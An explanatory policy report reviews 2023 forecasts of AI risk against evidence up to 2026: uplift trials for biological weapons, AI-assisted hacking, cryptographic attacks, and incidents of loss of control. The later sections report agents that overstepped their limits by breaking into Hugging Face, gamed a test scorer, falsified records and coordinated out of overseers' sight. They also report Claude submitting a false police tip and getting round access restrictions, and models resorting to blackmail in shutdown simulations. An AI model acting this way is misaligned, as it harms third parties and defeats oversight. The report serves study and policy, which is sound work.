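At the July 2023 Senate hearing, Dario Amodei warned that within two to three years AI might supply all the hard-to-find expertise needed for a biological attack, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". More people would then be technically capable of a large-scale attack, but he didn't predict whether any of them would attempt one.

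Senator Richard Blumenthal dropped these qualifications at the same hearing. Amodei had described a conditional risk that a tool would exist, but Blumenthal gave a timeframe for the danger itself. According to The Washington Times (2023), he told the witnesses that several of them expected the gravest biological dangers to appear in two years, and that it might take less time.

Amodei's condition about safeguards was hard to meet from the start. He warned that attackers could get around a careful company by stealing a model, building their own or altering one that anyone can download, so Anthropic's safeguards alone could never be enough.

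### The first experiments

The early public studies suggested that models added little to what people could already find online. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the results of an exercise in which RAND, an American research institute, had teams play attackers planning a biological attack. RAND had no obvious reason to play down the danger, since its chief executive had raised concerns similar to Amodei's with senators in March 2023.

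In a RAND study, 15 groups of three people planned a biological attack (Walsh, 2024). According to AI CERTs, each group spent up to 80 hours on its plan, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. Judges scored the plans' viability on a nine-point scale, and plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

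OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use its model GPT-4 as well. The biologists who received GPT-4 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Participants did five written tasks covering the stages from choosing an agent to releasing it, and specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

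With GPT-4, experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain each one. But each comparison had only about 25 people per group, and OpenAI acknowledged that an experiment of this size could detect only very large effects. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". Walsh warned policymakers against treating either study as conclusive.

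OpenAI also noticed that participants found detailed online instructions for working with dangerous agents more easily than it had expected. This weakens Amodei's premise that the missing knowledge was hard to find. A model adds less if the information is already public, but then the difficulty of finding it no longer protects anyone.

### Why companies tightened their safeguards

The companies' own results changed in 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies, reports that an earlier Anthropic trial with 30 experts found no significant benefit from Claude 3. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In a later trial, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Those trials tested planning,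 and an eight-person Anthropic trial in a laboratory found no evidence of a benefit.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planning results contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. It also notes that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, sometimes of only eight to ten people. Anthropic was acting on thin evidence and said openly that the decision was a precaution.

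OpenAI expected to reach the same point soon. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company thought some successors of its o3 model would be classed as high-risk under its safety rules, partly because they might help people with little or no scientific training. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI said it would not "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It described training models to handle risky requests safely, monitoring use, hiring experts to try to defeat the protections, and securing the models against theft.

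By September 2026, Anthropic was worried about skilled users as well as beginners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. For its newest models, "the evidence is no longer certain", so it blocked a wide range of biological research questions on models such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger, but these limits do not prove that it exists.

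### Beginners in a real laboratory

The largest public test of practical work ran from June to August 2025, at the beginning of the period Amodei had named. The research organisation Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone through five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a standard research virus, not a dangerous one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

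An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no scientific instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

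Four beginners with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The researchers and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had both overestimated how many beginners would succeed and how much the models would help. The researchers had expected 40.4% to succeed with models and 18.8% without, and the panel had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people succeeded that the headline comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other measures favoured the models. With models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

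In an analysis that they chose after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times. That upper limit makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, at least for beginners.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. AI companies might welcome a result showing that their models do little to help attackers. However, the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and wrote their analysis plan before they knew who had used a model, which made it difficult for anyone to influence the result.

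### Why test scores may not carry over to practical work

Models help beginners much more on computer-based tests. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison.

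Models also do well without human help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with about 22% for experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents matched or exceeded experts at tasks combining biology and software, although the comparison included only a small number of people. These results could understate models' abilities, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then score lower.

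These scores differ from the laboratory results partly because specialists write the tests, and their questions use the right technical terms and include the relevant facts. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which facts to include, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and that 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video is a good way to show manual technique.

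Time may be another reason. Suppose a beginner with a search engine has a 20% chance of answering a planning question correctly in an afternoon, and a model raises that to 80%. If eight weeks of searching would bring the person without a model to 70%, most of the advantage disappears by then, and both people still have to do the physical work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a less reassuring explanation, based on participants' conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. The original analysis of one task counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which seemed to show that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and later used those. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked.

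The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Models had frequently given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The 29 may have been unusually capable, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, a weakness of the 2025 models accounted for part of what had looked like a lasting barrier of manual skill.

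Other biosecurity specialists think policymakers rely too much on that barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the beginners without a model learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But only about one in 15 of that group completed all the core tasks, even in a laboratory equipped for them.

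Trials that recruit only novices could also miss the people whom a model helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than a complete novice does, because that person can ask better questions and judge the answers.

### The biological forecast after its deadline

Amodei's deadline passed in July 2026 without a public trial showing that models could supply everything a beginner lacked. Active Site used models without safety filters, so its tests are relevant to his condition about safeguards. But the participants had models from the start of his two-to-three-year window, and later ones were considerably better, so the tests can't establish whether his forecast was right. He was right that models would improve quickly at this work, but it remains uncertain whether they reached the level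 he described by his deadline.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of AI use in biological work outside of tests, all involving working scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. Some were drafting plans for research on making viruses spread more easily or evade the immune system, and others were redesigning toxins. Such research can lead to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons. Anthropic doesn't allege that any of the scientists intended harm, and it doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

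The cases are more informative about safeguards. In one, filters restricted a researcher studying bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which helped mostly with clerical work. In another, a reseller used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse, and regained access to Claude within days of being banned. The safeguards reduced the help available from Anthropic but couldn't stop people from going elsewhere, as Amodei had warned in 2023.

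Misuse is harder to control when anyone can download the model. The AI company Reflection tested whether its downloadable model Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing downloadable model, did (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The participants did no laboratory work, and the comparison measures only how much help Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already provides.

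### Break-ins with real victims

The 2023 warnings about hacking were less specific, but there is now much more evidence for them. Amodei listed cybersecurity among the areas where he feared large-scale misuse within two to three years. He offered no study like the biological one, and wrote only that Anthropic suspected "similar misuse may be possible" there.

In November 2025 Anthropic described the espionage campaign in which it said AI had done most of the work. Its September 2026 report covers further operations between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations in the table were all attacks on real organisations by people who used Claude.

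| Attackers, according to Anthropic | Targets | Harm recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Spies with links to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Theft of over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, email from at least eight organisations, and drone technology |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Companies including a technology provider, an airline and software suppliers | Theft of more than a terabyte of data from one company, including millions of payment-card records, followed by a ransom demand |
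| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Theft of personal data about students and citizens |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Theft of about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

In many of these operations, people chose the targets while AI agents did much of the technical work. In one ShinyHunters case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The Russian group set up agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it.

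Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but there is no control group of hackers without AI to test this judgement against. Russian spies and ShinyHunters were breaking into organisations before they had these models, so some of the victims would probably have lost their data anyway. The activist's campaign is better evidence that AI widens the range of possible attackers, since one person targeted several kinds of organisation.

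Anthropic sees only its own users and can report only the misuse it detects. It also chose these cases for being notable rather than typical. They show that people use AI to commit serious crimes, but not how common this is or how much AI has increased the number of such crimes. The recorded harm is mainly stolen data and attempted extortion, which is serious for the victims but far less severe than the mass deaths or crippled power grids in the most alarming forecasts.

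In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter predicting that AI attacks would become more frequent and more complicated in the coming months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some of the concern came from incidents in which AI agents had broken into systems without being told to. In early September, OpenAI said that its new Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

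### Flaws in cryptography

Researchers using AI have also found weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps digital communication secure. They found these through research rather than attacks, and nobody has reported any harm from them. The best-documented weakness is in HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or message is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

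Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better way to break the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw. The attack reduced the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and no working system used HAWK, so the discovery put nobody's data at risk. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the result on 28 July.

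The researcher who worked with Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped manage the project. Amodei had feared this kind of change, in which a model supplies expertise that its user lacks, although here it happened inside an AI company with a model that few outsiders could use.

Claude also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still completely impractical, and it doesn't work on the full cipher. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack was much easier to confirm because anyone can run its code on a small version and see whether it recovers the key. Even a computer-checked proof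 of the AES result would need an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public" and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and both moved the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

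CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that internet security was not about to collapse. The companies haven't published their methods, so the public can't judge how much time there is. Someone else could find the flaws without stealing anything from either company, because the flaws have always existed and, as the companies acknowledge, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

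### What a legislator can learn from each record

Some laws now cover biological and cyber attacks together, but the kind of evidence available for each differs. Hackers can make thousands of attempts at little expense, and victims, insurers and AI companies have records of them. Legislators can ask how many attacks involved AI, what they cost and which protections failed, then revise the rules as answers come in. The main uncertainty is how many attacks would have happened without AI.

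There may be no biological attacks to count until a disaster happens. Suppose a serious biological attack would occur about once every ten years without AI and once every five years with it. The chance of no attack in three years would be about 74% without AI and 55% with it. Three years without an attack are likely in both cases, so they are weak evidence about whether AI has doubled the danger. Three years without any AI-assisted hacking would have been much more informative.

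Legislators therefore depend on tests to judge biological risk, and these tests go out of date quickly. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and the explanation based on participants' conversations appeared that November. By then, the models tested were more than a year old. Before relying on any biological study, a legislator would need to know which models it tested, what help the comparison group had and whether anyone did practical work. More frequent laboratory trials would reduce the delay, but they are slow and expensive, and no ethical trial can have volunteers make a weapon.

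A lack of evidence that AI has helped attackers is also not enough to conclude that a new model is safe. If nobody reports AI-assisted hacking in a country, its companies may not be looking for it. If a biology trial finds no significant benefit from using an AI model, the trial may have been too small or the model too old.

### What defenders gain

The same abilities help people defend computer systems. Claude found the flaw in HAWK before anyone depended on it, and the American standards agency publishes candidates for review so that flaws can be found at that stage. The signatories of the August letter said that AI was already helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up over years. They described a "defenders' window" in which organisations could make their systems much safer if they acted quickly.

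Whether defenders benefit depends on who gets the strongest models first and how quickly organisations use what they learn. OpenAI tried to give defenders a head start by letting trusted testers use Astra's strongest abilities before others. But Anthropic reports that models already find software flaws faster than people can assess and fix them. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw.

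Defence is slower in biology than in computing. Even if AI designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours. If AI improved attackers' and defenders' abilities equally, the danger would therefore be greater in biology. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* proposes giving trusted specialists access to the company's models, speeding up the development of medical treatments and building earlier warning systems.

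Biological safeguards also block some people who could help. A scientist developing a vaccine may ask the same question as someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't reliably tell them apart. It now believes it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

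## Have AI systems acted outside human control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs or filling in web forms, as well as writing text.) Loss of control had been among the most speculative fears senators heard about in 2023. They could now compare that fear with the break-in and several smaller incidents at Anthropic.

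### Why a machine might resist correction

Stuart Russell told senators that the real problem was machines' competence, though films had taught people to worry about machines becoming conscious. He called the basic failure, a machine pursuing a badly specified goal, the King Midas problem. His argument applies even if the machine is neither conscious nor afraid of dying.

A machine could resist correction even if engineers never programmed it to preserve itself. Suppose its objective is a high score on a test. If someone switches it off halfway through, it gets no score. A machine that plans well enough will calculate that it scores better when nobody interrupts it, when it has more computers, and when people don't know what it is doing. To resist, it would have to predict the interruption, have some way to prevent it, and calculate that trying was worth the risk of getting caught.

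Neither Russell nor Yoshua Bengio told senators when AI might escape human control. Bengio's "few years or decades" referred to AI with broadly human abilities, as did Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 5 to 20 years, which Russell quoted. Russell thought several breakthroughs were still missing, including a way for AI to manage its activity over long periods, and that nobody could predict when they would come. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. The story is a reason not to be complacent, but it is poor evidence about timing because people rarely retell cases where a dismissed technology never arrived.

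Sceptics replied that language models had no objectives to protect. Emily Bender and her co-authors had called them "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without understanding them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that people seek dominance because of how they evolved, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce that drive. Russell conceded that the models of 2023 had no memory beyond the text they were processing and had difficulty devising complex plans.

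Russell still worried that models would absorb human goals, citing an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Even if the chatbot was only imitating love stories, that would fit Russell's argument that imitating people who pursue goals can produce goal-directed behaviour. Once an agent has entered a company's servers, it makes little difference to the company whether the agent really wanted to get in.

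### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In the test, each agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

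Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's developers that the specified flaw is unusable in about 30–40% of the programs. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a shared system for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed in these notes had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

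The table combines OpenAI's and METR's accounts.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the shared software system. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online |
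| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, which by then have administrator access to one of its own research clusters |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert came six days after Hugging Face ended the break-in and three days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have reacted sooner to some early signs. It already used software elsewhere to monitor agents' written reasoning, and found that running it on these tests would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)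 concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

METR estimated that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

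The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the login details for the company's messaging system. They also used four accounts belonging to other people on four outside services. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data. The recorded harm is much smaller than in the worst human-led attacks that Anthropic reported the same year.

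### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's July statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding the test's solutions. METR reached a different view after reading the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they had also read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the text. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

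The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test never made that check. They could have passed by submitting the text they already had. Instead, they spent days attacking two companies' systems without improving their scores. The episode resembles the King Midas problem on a small scale, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability and the agents pursued the score.

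Many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway. One paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". The refusals show that capable agents do not always end up breaking rules, so training probably has some influence over which ones do.

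Training also appears to have made the problem worse, according to OpenAI's own data. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code, and training then rewarded the behaviour. Agents also sent each other forbidden messages more often. OpenAI thinks this began because it had trained models to work together on some tasks, and they did the same where it wasn't allowed.

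The account of motives is less certain than the account of damage. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making mistakes and describing other agents too charitably, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

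### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's models had also entered real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases, the earliest from January 2026, all in tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic still faulted the models for tending to disregard evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

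The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that these incidents did not begin with a model deciding to break out. This makes them weaker evidence for the loss-of-control forecast than the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic scanned the 481 million transcripts after an earlier search of about 141,000 had missed the fourth case. Software flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious. Like METR, Anthropic relied on an AI model to report on AI models.

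The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. A configuration error can't explain this, because the institute had provided the internet access deliberately. It no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests.

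On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its own tests and everyday internal work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic told the White House and the agencies, and judged the real-world impact minimal. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic did not name the organisations.

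On 18 July, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes what Claude submitted, including "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of anyone.

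A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The notification came 81 days after the tip.

The tip, which made headlines, is a poor example of a machine defying its instructions. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out forms in general. Almost any employee would have known that what Claude did was wrong, but no list of prohibitions can cover every such action. The cases in which Claude got around a fee or an access restriction fit the forecast better because a barrier was already in place.

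Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. After the earlier break-ins, it had also built software that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

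### How the incidents compare with the forecast

Russell had listed things a capable machine with a badly specified goal might do. The Hugging Face attack matches some of them much better than others.

| Russell's forecast | Closest evidence from the attack | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues a badly specified goal | Agents attacked a company in pursuit of a test score | Very little |
| It acquires resources | Agents obtained internet access, login details and control of servers | No sign that they wanted these for anything beyond the tests |
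| It deceives people | At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying records of their actions, and about 7% did so | The falsifications METR found were small trials, and the agents wrote about fooling a scorer, not people |
| It prevents human interference | Agents worked around technical barriers | OpenAI describes no agent that tried to avoid being switched off |

When Hugging Face locked the agents out, some assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. One posted a notice that its login no longer worked. A system determined to keep its access would behave differently, but these agents may not have realised that the lockout was deliberate.

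Simulations provide some evidence of AI systems resisting shutdown. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with fictional company emails indicating that it was about to be replaced. The model resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios, The Jerusalem Post reported, and other companies' models behaved similarly. The scenarios were designed to provoke a conflict, so the figure doesn't indicate how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in the original tests.

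It is harder to say whether the agents had lasting aims. Each agent's task ended with its run, but the project on the message board did not depend on any one agent. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a newcomer with a larger computing budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results, because the findings would help the rest. That is almost the opposite of self-preservation, but it could still make agents harder to control, since stopping one would not end the project.

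A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and use of the board then fell sharply. But some carried on until Hugging Face locked them out the next day, and OpenAI reports that agents kept breaking into its own systems until 19 July. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. It also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that question was outside the agreed scope.

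A sceptic can explain the whole incident as a security failure. OpenAI told models to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks, turned off safeguards, left a route to the internet and missed warnings for weeks. One specialist told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was a bit like telling a student to be as bad as possible, locking the door and leaving for the weekend. A security expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* called the rogue AI narrative "definitely overblown", though the speed of the attack impressed him. OpenAI's later tests support this explanation. When it ran the agents with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

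Those who take the forecast more seriously can accept all of this. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw. The agents chose the target, found unknown weaknesses in software that OpenAI had tested, and recruited others. The specialist who compared them to a student also said that the attack showed more autonomy than anyone had yet seen from a language model in a hacking operation. And a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. As a rough illustration, it would turn 700 attackers into seven, and a single agent founded the message board. (Seven might also have achieved nothing, since so much of the attack depended on cooperation.)

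The two readings are compatible, because poor security is one way to lose control. The agents plainly acted against OpenAI's wishes, but it is doubtful that OpenAI couldn't readily stop them, which loss of control also requires. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, so it could intervene, but for 11 days after the new message board appeared it didn't know that it needed to.

The incidents are strong evidence that agents will cross boundaries without being told to, and that they can sustain a complicated effort for days. It was reasonable to doubt the second point in 2023, when models could barely plan. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI developers. But none of this demonstrates a route to human extinction. An agent would need goals that conflict with human survival, the means to act on them against determined opposition,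 and enough time before anyone stopped it. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face's staff shut them out within about two days of the main break-in.

### The Senate's rogue AI hearing

In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and demanded internal records from OpenAI by 1 October. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley's letter cited the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and asked who would be liable "when AI goes rogue". Hawley also accused OpenAI of giving the outside investigators too little information. METR had thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and said the company had supplied more transcripts whenever METR asked. But Hawley was right that the investigators' view was limited, because their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack.

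On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the break-in violated the state's law on unauthorised access to computers. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the incident was serious, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

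Hawley's subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held its hearing the next day. Sam Altman declined an invitation, so the senators heard about OpenAI's agents from outsiders. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. According to METR's written report, the agents wrote about hiding it from an automated scorer. A senator who heard only the testimony could easily have concluded that the agents were plotting against their human supervisors.

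Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that models already knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and called the recent incidents "our warning shots". He expected that AI companies could have fully automated researchers within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI systems might then take charge of building their successors, with people supervising less and less. The Hugging Face attack provides little evidence about either forecast, because the agents involved were cheating on a test rather than improving themselves.

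Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos, described an attack led by a person, in which AI helped the attacker try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This is misuse, not loss of control, and the two need different remedies. Better training might stop an agent from attacking a utility on its own, but it won't help much if an attacker uses a model that has no safeguards.

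Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might already cover some cases, but he expected confusing court rulings and preferred a clearer law. Criminal law fits less well because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act, and nobody has alleged that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability for death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure caused by agents, so that a company would pay even if it was careful.

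His version is narrower than Hawley's and would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody and took some private data from a website. Hawley's rule would have covered it, but the amount owed might have been small. Either rule would depend on someone finding out about an incident. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many incidents, and the false tip in Philadelphia went unreported for almost three months.

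Senators disagreed most sharply over China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, agreed: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked inside the country. His argument does not settle whether Beijing would slow the development of more capable models.

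Gallego also asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language they couldn't follow, and he knew of no reliable way to monitor such a system. METR could work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face only because most of their reasoning was readable, and OpenAI's new monitoring depends on readable reasoning too.

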